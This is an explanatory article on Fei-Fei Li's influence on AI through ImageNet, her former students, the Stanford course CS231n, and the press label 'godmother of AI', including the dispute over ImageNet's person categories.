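# Fei-Fei Li's influence on AI through her students, the CS231n course and the "godmother of AI" label

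## ImageNet and the researchers trained in Li's laboratory

Fei-Fei Li (born 1976) is a Chinese-American computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with interpreting images. She is best known for leading the creation of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network won an ImageNet-based contest by a wide margin, and most of the field adopted neural networks soon afterwards. Li has also influenced AI through her former students, the Stanford course CS231n, and her public reputation as what the press calls the "godmother of AI".

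Li came to the United States at 16, studied physics at Princeton and received her doctorate from the California Institute of Technology in 2005, with a thesis that combined computer models of vision with experiments on human sight. She taught at the University of Illinois, then at Princeton from 2007, and moved to Stanford in 2009, where she directed the AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. The World Economic Forum's *Fei-Fei Li* profile dates her leave at Google Cloud, as chief scientist for AI, from January 2017 to September 2018. During that time, Google faced a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In 2019 she co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) with John Etchemendy, the university's former provost. She uses "human-centered AI" to mean AI that people design and govern for human benefit, and that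 augments people without replacing them. The term does not specify which systems meet that aim. She co-founded World Labs in 2024 and became chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD when it bought World Labs in November 2026.

### How the team built ImageNet

At Princeton, Li's office was next to that of Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) traces ImageNet to their conversations. WordNet is a kind of dictionary that the psychologist George Miller began in 1985. It groups words with the same meaning into sets and links the sets by "is a" relations, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. Li wanted to attach about a thousand pictures to each of its nouns. She reasoned from child development that a child can name a thing at a glance only after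 seeing many examples, and that a program might need the same. Few colleagues were keen. Olga Russakovsky, who later became Li's student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models," and collecting pictures looked like clerical work.

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes the method in full. The categories came from WordNet, which has a separate entry for each meaning of a word, so pictures of a river bank and of a bank that lends money would go into different categories.

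Next the team gathered candidate images by entering each category's synonyms into several search engines. The engines returned at most a thousand results per query, so the team ran more queries. For "whippet" it also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", because WordNet's definition of a whippet includes the words "dog" and "greyhound". It also translated the terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category. Most were useless, because only about one in ten image search results was correct at the time.

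The team then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to weed out the bad images. Workers saw a definition and a batch of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained the thing defined. They made mistakes, and disagreed more about fine distinctions than coarse ones, so some categories needed more votes per image than others. Deng and colleagues had at least ten people vote on a first sample of images in each category, and used the results to estimate how likely a given tally was to be right. Two "yes" votes with no dissent meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat. For a Burmese cat, two such votes meant 83%, and three meant 90%. The team then collected votes on each remaining image in the category until its score passed a set threshold. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2008 and 2010.

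As described in the 2009 paper, ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Its twelve branches included mammals, vehicles, tools and fruit, but none covered people. When a separate group of people checked 80 randomly chosen categories, 99.7% of the labels were right. That accuracy is impressive, but it measures only whether the object was in the picture. Workers were told to accept any picture containing the object, however cluttered, so a correct label could still describe a minor part of the scene.

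Deng and colleagues planned for ImageNet to reach 50 million images within two years. It stopped at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which was still far larger than any earlier hand-checked collection.

Jia Deng, the paper's first author, built much of ImageNet. He was a Princeton graduate student, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jia Deng* entry lists Fei-Fei Li and Kai Li (no relation) as the advisers for his 2012 doctorate. Kai Li was a senior Princeton specialist in computer systems who was already working on image search. According to Schwarz, he championed the project when few others did, and he is also an author of the 2009 paper. The work most closely tied to Fei-Fei Li's name therefore had a second senior backer, who had his own grants and his own interest in storing and searching large amounts of data. Deng followed Fei-Fei Li to Stanford, later taught at the University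 of Michigan, and is now a professor of computer science at Princeton.

### The challenge and the turn to neural networks

The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that Li's group ran from 2010 to 2017, gave researchers a reason to use the dataset. It covered a subset of 1,000 categories. The group took the format from PASCAL VOC, an older European contest. In 2010 PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and about 20,000 images, while the ImageNet contest had nearly 1.5 million images. Entrants trained their programs on labelled pictures and then ran them on new ones whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because many photographs showed several objects but had only one label, each program got five guesses per picture, and the organisers counted an error only when all five were wrong.

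Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the winning results for the first five years:

| Year | Winner | Approach | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two US universities | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional neural network | 16.4% |
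| 2013 | Clarifai | Several such networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet. It was a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image and learns from examples what those filters should detect. Earlier winners had relied on features that researchers designed by hand. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters and trained on graphics chips. The 2012 runner-up, which used the older methods, had an error of 26.2%. The gap between the two was about four times the winners' improvement from 2010 to 2011. With extra ImageNet pictures for training, the Toronto team reduced its error to 15.3%. The following year 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and nearly all of them used convolutional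 networks.

The opening lecture of Li's course *CS231n* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) attributes modern AI to the combination of neural networks, graphics chips and big data, and gives the lack of a good dataset as a reason why deep learning stayed out of the mainstream in the 2000s. Li has an interest in this account, but the ImageNet contest results fit it. Convolutional networks had read handwritten digits on cheques in the 1990s without taking over computer vision, so the network design alone had not been enough. The data alone had not been enough either, since the winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests also had ImageNet and improved slowly.

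The 2009 paper also shows that Li's team did not build ImageNet specifically to test neural networks. The paper's three demonstrations used other techniques, such as comparing a new picture with its nearest matches in the database. Li was betting that scale would help whatever method came along, and it ended up helping neural networks, which Hinton's group had kept developing. Another large dataset could quite possibly have served the same purpose a few years later, since several groups were assembling bigger collections by then. The case for Li's influence is that ImageNet was ready, checked by hand and free to researchers when hardware became powerful enough to train large neural networks on it.

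### Olga Russakovsky and AI4ALL

Olga Russakovsky joined the project at Stanford and helped run the challenge. She and Deng share first authorship of the long paper on it, published in a journal in 2015. Its twelve authors include Andrej Karpathy, with Li listed last. The paper reports the winners and documents how the organisers chose categories, had workers draw boxes around objects, and scored programs on finding every object in a scene, which is much harder than naming one. Russakovsky's thesis of the same year, *Scaling Up Object Detection*, was on that harder task. She is now an associate professor at Princeton, where ImageNet began.

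Russakovsky also worked with Li to open AI to more people. As a student, Russakovsky had been the only woman in her laboratory and had nearly given up on computer science before Li arrived at Stanford. In 2015 the two started SAILORS, a summer camp at Stanford that taught AI to girls finishing ninth grade. The camp grew in 2017 into AI4ALL, a nonprofit supported by Melinda French Gates and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. By 2018 five more universities, including Princeton and Berkeley, had their own programmes.

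Russakovsky has said that the people who build AI are too alike, but that a more varied workforce would not by itself remove bias from the systems. In her research, she tries to remove some of that bias directly, for instance by training image models so that their predictions depend less on a person's race or gender.

### Juan Carlos Niebles and Timnit Gebru

Juan Carlos Niebles has known Li longer than any of the others, since her time at Illinois, and finished his doctorate at Princeton in 2011. He worked on recognising what people are doing in video. In an early paper with Li and Hongcheng Wang, he used a program to find small patches where the picture changed sharply in both space and time, such as a swinging arm. The program sorted the patches into recurring types, then looked for types that tended to occur together. It distinguished walking, boxing and waving as different mixtures of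 these types without anyone having labelled the clips beforehand, whereas ImageNet took an enormous labelling effort. Niebles later taught in Colombia and worked as a senior researcher at Stanford, where he and Li taught CS131, the introductory computer vision course. He then became a research director at Salesforce, the business software company.

Timnit Gebru completed her doctorate under Li at Stanford in 2017. For her best-known student project, she worked with Li, Deng and others to train a network to identify the make, model and year of some 22 million vehicles in 50 million Google Street View images from 200 American cities. They matched the vehicles to census and voting records in some counties, then used the pattern to estimate income, race, education and voting in the rest. Cities where the images showed more sedans than pickup trucks had an 88% chance of voting Democratic in the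 next presidential election, and the others had an 82% chance of voting Republican. The researchers proposed the method as a cheap supplement to surveys that cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also shows how much a company with enough street photographs could infer about a neighbourhood without asking its residents.

Gebru later studied such dangers. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru went on to co-lead Google's AI ethics team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models. She says Google fired her; Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed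 AI Research Institute, which is independent of the large companies. Of the four, she has the most definite public position on AI risk. She argues that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the harm companies do now to low-paid data workers and to people their systems misjudge.

### The dispute over the "person" categories

ImageNet drew the same kind of criticism. As it grew after 2009, it took in 2,832 categories of people from WordNet, which includes insults. In *Excavating AI* (2019), the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen reported finding a child in sunglasses filed under "failure, loser", a woman in a bikini under a string of sexual slurs, and categories such as "Bad Person" and "Hypocrite". To publicize the problem, they trained a program on the person categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*. Visitors uploaded a portrait and the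 program gave them a label, often an offensive one.

Crawford and Paglen make three objections that can be judged separately. They object to the slurs used as labels, which are indefensible and which nobody defended. They also object that the images came from search engines without the knowledge of the people in them, which is true of nearly all the photographs. Their deepest objection is to sorting people into kinds by how they look, which they consider a political act even when the label is polite.

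The essay does not establish that these labels had spread into working products. AlexNet and its successors trained on the challenge's 1,000 categories, which include only three kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers mostly used ImageNet for object recognition, and they built *Roulette* to expose the worst of the data. It showed what a program could learn from the full dataset, which anyone could download for most of a decade.

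Li, Deng and Russakovsky replied in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), with two younger Princeton researchers, Yang and Qinami, as first authors. The team had twelve graduate students review all 2,832 of ImageNet's person categories. The students marked a category unsafe if it was offensive in itself, like a slur, or if it could give offence when misapplied, like a religion or a sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 unsafe, more than half. When ImageNet's creators built the dataset in 2009, they had dropped every entry that WordNet's definitions flagged as offensive or derogatory, but WordNet had flagged too few.

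Many of the 1,239 remaining categories had a subtler fault: a photograph can't show that someone is, for example, a philanthropist. The 2009 voting system was supposed to weed out such categories because workers would disagree about the images, but workers sometimes agreed on a stereotype. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian", for which search engines and voters had together selected pictures of people in festival costume, which Bahamians seldom wear. The team therefore asked workers to rate how easily each word calls up an image, on a scale from 1 to 5, and kept only the 158 categories that scored high.

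The team also labelled 13,900 of the remaining pictures by apparent skin colour, gender and age, found some groups badly underrepresented, and designed a tool to let users draw a balanced sample. It decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, for ethical reasons. The team, which included Li, Deng and Russakovsky, argued that better algorithms alone will probably not make such systems fair and that the data has to change too.

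The timing suggests that the team began the clean-up before its critics published *Excavating AI*. By the team's account, the project started in September 2018, and downloads of the full dataset had been off since January 2019, months before the essay. *Excavating AI* itself mentions that the person categories were "down for maintenance". However, the team announced its plans only in September 2019, as *Roulette* was drawing attention. The Art Newspaper (2019) quoted Crawford and Paglen that month welcoming a first step "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was", but doubting that technical repairs would reach the deeper problem. They also spoke of removing half of 1.5 million images. The proportion is right, but the team counted 600,040 images out of about 1.18 million.

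In March 2021, ImageNet removed 2,702 person categories, according to its announcement (ImageNet, 2021). That would leave 130, but the paper had recommended keeping 158. The downloadable files seem to follow the paper. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, count 19,167 categories in the new version, 2,674 fewer than before, which would leave exactly 158 person categories. The team also released a version of the challenge pictures with the faces blurred, and found that programs trained on it lost very little accuracy. The blurring partly answers the complaint about consent, for people who happened to be in the background of a picture of something else.

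Luccioni and Crawford still found troubling images and categories in the cleaned version, and they repeat the objection to classifying people by appearance, which no amount of filtering could meet. Crawford is hardly a neutral judge here, but their most damaging finding is a simple count. Of 65 image models in a widely used public library, only one was trained on the cleaned dataset, although 20 dated from after its release. Twenty-four were trained on the 2011 version, which ImageNet no longer offers but which evidently still circulates in copies that Li's team had no way to recall.

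### The problem of credit

The careers of Deng, Russakovsky, Niebles and Gebru are not a reliable measure of Li's teaching, because Princeton and Stanford admit very few applicants, and the students they admit tend to do well under many advisers. According to her curriculum vitae, Russakovsky had earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Stanford, the latter under Serafim Batzoglou, two years before Li arrived there, and she later had two more advisers at Carnegie Mellon. Deng was also advised by Kai Li. A fair test would compare Li's students with those who entered the same departments in the same years but joined other vision laboratories. Without that comparison, Li can most safely be credited with the work she visibly took part in: the decision to build ImageNet, the papers she wrote with her students, and the summer camp.

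Their opinions are even harder to trace to her. Li has held senior posts at Google and now at AMD, while Gebru founded an institute to work outside such companies. Niebles went into corporate research, and Deng and Russakovsky stayed in universities. On fairness, some influence ran from student to teacher. When Li, Deng and Russakovsky set out to repair ImageNet, they cited Gebru and Buolamwini's study of facial analysis programs as evidence that unbalanced data does harm, and described the pair's test set as a rare example of a collection designed to avoid this problem.

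## The CS231n course and its first teachers, Andrej Karpathy and Justin Johnson

CS231n is Stanford's course on deep learning for computer vision. It began in January 2015, when Andrej Karpathy, one of Li's doctoral students, taught most of it. Justin Johnson, another of her students, worked on it from the start. Li's contribution to the course is easier to judge than her influence on a student's career, because the old course pages list who lectured, who wrote what and who held office hours.

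### Building a classifier by hand

Students write the main parts of a neural network themselves before they use software that supplies them. Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* (2017) lists the first assignment as due a week before the lecture on libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. The assignment covers four ways to classify pictures. The simplest, k-nearest neighbours, compares a new picture with stored ones and takes the most common label among the closest matches. It learns nothing in advance, so classifying each new picture takes a long time. It can also mislabel pictures, because two pictures with similar pixels can show quite different things.

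Students then write linear classifiers, which have one weight per pixel for each class. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds up the results. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

The course's slides show a photograph of a cat, which a poor classifier scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, then divides each result by the sum of all three, 188.7.

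| Class | Score | e to that power | Probability | Gradient | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.130 | −0.870 | 4.07 |
| Car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.869 | +0.869 | 4.23 |
| Frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.001 | +0.001 | −1.70 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, here −ln 0.130, or about 2.04. A classifier that gave all three classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, so this one does worse than guessing. Students can use the same arithmetic to check their code. With ten classes and small random starting weights, the loss should start near ln 10, or about 2.30, and a very different figure usually means there is a bug.

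The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a score rises. For softmax, it equals the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. Training moves each score against its gradient. With a step of size 1, the "cat" score rises by 0.87 and the "car" score falls by 0.87, while the "frog" score barely moves because its probability was close to zero. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.46 and the loss drops to 0.78.

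A real program changes the weights, not the scores. The gradient for each weight is the gradient for its class's score times the pixel value that the weight multiplies. For this picture, the three scores still move in the proportions shown in the table. But the new weights also change the scores of all other pictures, so the program takes many small steps over thousands of examples.

The assignment ends with a two-layer network, which computes intermediate values from the pixels and then the scores from those values. Students train it by backpropagation. Their program finds the gradients for the scores as before, then multiplies them by the second layer's weights to find how much each intermediate value affected the loss. It uses those results and the pixel values to get the gradients for the first layer. Deeper networks repeat the procedure layer by layer. A modern library does this in a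 line or two, but someone who has written the steps by hand is more likely to work out why a network has stopped learning.

Later assignments cover convolutional networks and the standard libraries. Students also choose a project, which counted for 40% of the grade in 2015.

### Who made the course

Karpathy writes on his old Stanford page that he designed CS231n with Li and was its primary instructor. This is his own account, but the course's records support it. When the 2016 class ended, its *Schedule and Syllabus* thanked Karpathy for the notes and lectures, Johnson for the assignments and lectures, and "Fei-Fei Li for maintaining order". The last phrase is a joke, but the division of labour is probably accurate. In the first year, Li held one office hour a week, for research and project discussions, while Johnson and the other assistants mostly held two. Stanford (2016) lists fourteen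 weekly sessions for the second year, none with Li.

Li does not always get credit for designing the course. Deitke (2020), in *CNNs for Visual Recognition*, a set of student notes, lists her among the teachers but describes the course as "originally developed by Andrej Karpathy". That goes too far, since Karpathy himself shares the credit. Li's name comes first on the opening slides by Li, Karpathy and Johnson (2016), and she provided much of the subject matter. Stanford (2015) told students that much of the material would come from the ImageNet challenge, and that in the final assignment they would train a network with millions of parameters on ImageNet. A doctoral student could also hardly have added a course to Stanford's catalogue without a professor's support.

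The explanatory style that outsiders associate with CS231n seems to be mostly Karpathy's own, since he had learned to teach elsewhere. He had helped write the programming assignments for an online machine learning class by Andrew Ng, another Stanford professor. That class led to the teaching company Coursera. Karpathy had also written an introduction to neural networks for programmers with little mathematics. The course's home page still uses his ConvNetJS library to run a small network that classifies pictures in the visitor's browser.

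Li now gives few of the lectures. In Stanford's *Schedule* for 2025, she shares the first of 18 lectures with Ehsan Adeli and gives the last. Johnson gives five, and Adeli and Zane Durante give most of the others.

### Enrolment and wider use

Karpathy reports that 150 students enrolled in 2015, 330 in 2016 and 750 in 2017, a total of 1,230. The Stanford Daily's *The rise of AI in Stanford’s CS curricula* (2021), which draws on the university's course data, found that enrolment peaked in 2016–17 and then dropped slightly.

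Much of that growth would have happened without Li or Karpathy. According to The Stanford Daily, Stanford went from 25 AI-related computer science classes to 77 over the decade, and its general machine learning course grew from 318 students to 869. Stanford's language processing course peaked in the same year as CS231n. A general deep learning course started in 2017–18 and has drawn more than 800 students a year, which may explain why CS231n stopped growing.

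CS231n shared an unusual amount of its material. In 2015 the staff promised to put the assignments, notes and slides online for anyone, and said they hoped to build "a comprehensive resource on this topic". They added lecture videos in 2016, but soon had to take down the links. They apologised in a notice without giving a reason. Missing captions are a plausible explanation, because disability advocates were then suing Harvard and MIT over lectures without captions. *Harvard and MIT's Lack of Closed Captions*, a blog post about that lawsuit, later gained a link to a "related" post on CS231n, which suggests a connection but does not prove one.

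The 2016 lectures remained in circulation anyway. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, has 15 recordings from that year's course by Li and colleagues, and Narayanan (2017) turned the course into a checklist for people studying alone. Stanford published videos of nearly all the 2017 lectures. The 2018 recordings were not public, according to Machine Learning Mastery's *Stanford Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition Course Review*. The 2025 recordings probably are public, since *Stanford CS231n (2025)*, an outside learner's log, has entries between August and October for lectures with that year's titles. Recordings of the 2026 lectures go to Canvas, Stanford's internal teaching site.

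Instructors at other universities have borrowed from the course. Wehrwein assigns the CS231n notes as reading and reuses some slides in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, a lecture at Western Washington University. Erdem credits slides to Li, Karpathy and Johnson in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, for a class at Hacettepe University in Turkey, and Dhruv Batra did much the same at Georgia Tech.

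Former members of Li's group have also used the approach at other universities. Johnson taught Deep Learning for Computer Vision at the University of Michigan from 2019 and put his lectures online. Ranjay Krishna, another former student of Li's, teaches a similar course at the University of Washington. His first assignment covers nearest neighbours and linear classifiers, like the one at Stanford (Krishna, 2025, *Loss Functions*). The University of Washington's *Schedule* for 2026 begins with topics in nearly the same order as CS231n, then adds two lectures on interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and three on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

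The enrolment figures are the only firm count of learners, and none of the evidence here gives a worldwide total. Wallstreetcn's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*, a Chinese news report on Karpathy, credits his free teaching projects with helping "countless" developers understand neural networks. He has probably reached far more people online than at Stanford, but downloads and video views would be poor evidence of how many finished the assignments.

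### From image recognition to generated video

The first course, Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition, was almost entirely about recognising what is in a picture. The 2016 version, which the staff described as only slightly changed, went from linear classifiers to convolutional networks, then to finding objects, captioning images and analysing video. It came closest to today's models in a lecture partly on "soft attention", which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others.

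By 2022 the course covered 3D vision and had a lecture on transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. The 2025 schedule has separate lectures on both subjects, on robot learning, and on diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. It also has a lecture on training across many machines, which is more relevant to companies building large models than to students with one graphics chip.

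The 2026 course, now called Deep Learning for Computer Vision, keeps this range. The examples in the overview by Li and colleagues include a generated video of a paper cat walking through a paper neighbourhood, and in the third assignment students build a model that draws emojis from text. The opening weeks have changed much less. Students still write nearest-neighbour and softmax classifiers and a two-layer network, but they no longer write a support vector machine, an alternative to softmax that was part of the early classes' work.

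ImageNet is less prominent in CS231n than it once was. According to the 2015 course description, the final assignment would use ImageNet, and much of the course's material came from the ImageNet challenge. Stanford's 2026 description mentions neither, and students can apply large networks to problems of their choice. Li still covers ImageNet as part of the history she teaches in the opening lecture.

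The three assignments count for 45% of the 2026 grade, an in-class midterm for 20% and the project for 35%. In 2015 the exam counted for 15% and the project for 40%. Students may discuss ideas but may not look at solutions from other people or AI tools, or submit AI-generated responses. Li and colleagues tell them that late or incomplete work is better than breaking these rules. An early slide has "Vibe Coding??" above "CS231n Assignments??". Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) credits Karpathy with the idea of vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code.

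The ban makes sense for a course that teaches by having students write things out, but it is hard to enforce, because current AI models can easily do the first assignment and software marks the coding part. The exam and the poster session show the staff more clearly what students understand.

### What students learn about consequences

The course has included some material on how computer vision affects people. The 2022 schedule ends with two lectures in a part called "Human-Centered Applications and Implications". Olga Russakovsky gave one as a guest, on fairness in visual recognition. The other was on human-centered AI, and its only description in the schedule is "AI & healthcare". Jia Deng also gave a guest lecture that year, on technical problems such as estimating depth from pictures.

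Li gave the closing lecture on human-centered AI in 2025, and the 2026 plan ends with the same subject. The 2025 schedule lists no topics for her lecture, and hers is the only one without a link to slides. The best clue to its content is the 2022 entry, which suggests a lecture mainly about useful applications. The 2026 learning objectives also include asking which ethical and social questions to consider before deploying a system.

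The 2025 schedule has no lecture on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The nearest subject is adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a network misclassify them, which take up part of one lecture. In 2017 Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on the subject, gave a whole guest lecture on them.

The omission is not very surprising in a course on computer vision. Washington's 2026 schedule doesn't list alignment either, though it has a discussion session on the ethics of AI. Still, CS231n now covers language models, generated video and robots, and students could finish it without hearing why some researchers think such systems may become hard to control.

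### Karpathy's work with Li and afterwards

Karpathy came to Stanford in 2011 with degrees from the universities of Toronto and British Columbia. Li was his doctoral adviser, but before their main papers together he had already worked with Ng and others on learning from unlabelled video and on matching pictures with sentences.

Together they worked on getting computers to describe pictures. Their 2015 captioning system used a convolutional network to turn regions of an image into lists of numbers, and a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to do the same for the words of a sentence. They trained the two networks to give matching regions and words similar numbers. The training data paired whole sentences with whole pictures, so the system had to infer which region a word such as "dog" described. A second recurrent network then learned from these matches to write new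 descriptions word by word.

In 2016 Johnson joined them for DenseCap, which found and captioned many regions of a picture in one pass. It processed a 720-by-600-pixel image in 240 milliseconds, and they tested it on 94,000 images with 4.1 million captions. The three also studied the inner workings of recurrent networks trained on text, and found that some units tracked the length of a line while others switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. This was early interpretability research, although it explained only a few units. The course drew on these projects, and its 2016 and 2017 lectures on captioning link to Karpathy's code.

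Karpathy also tested how well a person could do at the ImageNet challenge. He practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures under the same five-guess rule as the programs. According to the paper Russakovsky led on the challenge, his error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for Google's winning 2014 network on the same pictures. A second person, who practised on only 100 pictures, had an error rate of 12% on a smaller sample.

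His score became the usual figure for human performance, and Microsoft researchers announced in 2015 that their network had beaten it with an error rate of 4.94%. This did not mean that computers could see as well as people. The human score came from one graduate student, and many of his mistakes came from failing to recognise fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, or from overlooking one of the categories. Networks made few such mistakes but had more trouble with small objects and distorted pictures. Karpathy notes on his Stanford page that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet.

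Karpathy joined OpenAI as a founding member, then led the AI team for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022. He returned to OpenAI in 2023, left again in 2024 and started Eureka Labs, an AI education company. On May 19, 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic. Wallstreetcn reports that he works in the group responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and that his task is to form a team that uses Anthropic's model Claude to speed up that research. In late July, after he removed Anthropic from his X profile, people on X claimed that he had resigned, which he denied.

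In October 2025, before he joined Anthropic, Karpathy made his best-known statement on timelines, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any intellectual job) was about a decade away. He expected it to arrive through gradual automation, and the danger he described was that people would slowly lose their understanding and control of the systems around them. When he joined Anthropic, he said the next few years would be especially important for large language models. That does not contradict his earlier estimate, but he now works on automating AI research, which many people with shorter timelines expect to speed up AI progress.

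### Johnson's path to World Labs

Johnson has stayed closer to Li. As her student, he worked with her on a fast way to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting, and the 2017 syllabus links to his code. After teaching at Michigan, he co-founded World Labs with her in 2024. He is one of the five instructors of CS231n in 2026.

When World Labs agreed to join AMD, it said that Johnson and another co-founder, Ben Mildenhall, would continue to lead its team with Li (World Labs, 2026). The announcement gave Li's new title but none for Johnson. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that the deal closed in November. Johnson has a much lower public profile than Karpathy and is not known for statements about AI timelines or catastrophic risk.

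## The "godmother of AI" label and the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize

Journalists were calling Li the "godmother of AI" by October 2023, and within a year headlines could use the phrase in place of her name. The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which she shared with six others in 2025, is a more formal and much narrower recognition, given to her for her work on data.

### Where the label came from

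It is unclear who coined the label. The earliest use with a firm date is a Bloomberg newsletter of October 26, 2023, headed "The Godmother of AI Calls for US 'Moonshot' Investment in the Technology". The headline didn't name Li, so its editors expected readers either to know the phrase or to work it out from "godfather of AI", which had been in the news since Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May. A day later, People of Color in Tech's *Fei-Fei Li Is The AI Pioneer Urging "Moonshot" Funding* (2023) said that Li "has been called" the godmother of AI. That hints at earlier uses, but the article was about the Bloomberg interview and may have copied the phrase.

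The "godfathers of AI" are Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks when few others did. The BBC's *AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li says she is 'proud to be different'* links their nickname to the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which the three men shared. Li's nickname did not come from an award, and she belongs to a later generation of researchers. At a panel with all three men in November 2025, she recalled reading their papers early in her career, according to a transcript by The Singju Post.

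The label spread quickly. On November 9, 2023, the Stanford AI Laboratory's website publicized Li's interview with CBS Mornings. The post, Duong's *Prof. Fei Fei Li featured in CBS Mornings the Age of AI* (2023), refers to her "being named" the godmother of AI, as if somebody had conferred the title. CBS News' *"Godmother of A.I." Fei-Fei Li on technology development* uses the label in its title and describes her as head of Stanford's AI laboratory, a position she had left in 2018.

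Two Fortune headlines show the change. In November 2023, the magazine covered Li's new memoir under the headline *Stanford AI professor Fei-Fei Li says we need more human-centered technology* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2023). Eleven months later, *'Godmother of AI' wants everyone to have a place* (Brice, 2024) used the label instead of her name. Reuters had used "AI godmother" the month before, when World Labs raised $230 million.

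Policy publications and campaign groups also use the label. *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, introduces her with it. So does Jones (2025) in *Fei-Fei Li, 'godmother of AI,' points to risks of cuts*, a Semafor story about research funding. The US National Organization for Women (NOW) uses it in the title of its page on her. A 2026 Stanford event page instead attributes the phrase to the popular press. When AMD agreed to buy World Labs in September 2026, TechCrunch's headline used Li's name rather than the label.

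### What Li thinks of it

Li says her first instinct was to reject the label. "I did cringe," she told a Fortune conference in October 2024, according to Brice. She decided not to reject it because men in science and technology are so often called founding fathers or godfathers. "If women are so readily rejecting that title, where is our voice?" she asked.

She had reached that position by November 2023, only weeks after the Bloomberg headline, when she told The Guardian that she wouldn't call herself the godmother of AI but accepted the description as a way to recognise women's work. The accounts of her discomfort all come from later interviews, so it's hard to tell how long it lasted. In an undated stage interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, transcribed in Coconote's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li's Insights on AI*, she accepts the title "100 percent". She sounded less enthusiastic in November 2025,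 when she told the BBC she was "okay now accepting this title" for the sake of the young women she works with and the girls who will follow them.

Li's argument is about what happens if women turn such titles down. It doesn't depend on whether this title is accurate, and any other prominent woman in AI could make the same argument.

### Arguments for and against such titles

Li had good reason to think that the press overlooks women. On December 3, 2023, The New York Times published a who's who of the people behind modern AI. Asian Hustle Network's *Fei-Fei Li's Exclusion from Influential List Fuels Debate on Gender Disparity* reports that the twelve names included Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but no women. A VentureBeat column replied that many problems of gender bias in AI are hard to solve, but that including Li and other women on such a list is not hard. Li led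 ImageNet, and it is difficult to define "behind modern AI" in a way that includes Zuckerberg but excludes her.

The "godmother of AI" label does more for Li than for other women in the field. In *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen contrasted the praise for Hinton's warnings in 2023 with the harassment of women at Google who had raised concerns years before. Li's former student Timnit Gebru had left Google after a dispute with the company, more than two years before Hinton left. Hinton was already known as the "godfather of AI" when he spoke, which probably helped him get a hearing.

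The best-known objections to these titles concern the men, but most of them also apply to Li. After Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the technology entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa argued in Fortune (2024) that focusing on individuals distorts how technology advances. He pointed to Paul Werbos and Shun'ichi Amari, whose earlier work on neural networks gets far less attention. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about LeCun in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*. He says The Wall Street Journal presented LeCun as a lonely doubter of large language models, when others had published such criticisms first and a survey found that most AI researchers shared LeCun's doubts. Marcus is one of those earlier critics, so he has a personal interest in who gets the credit.

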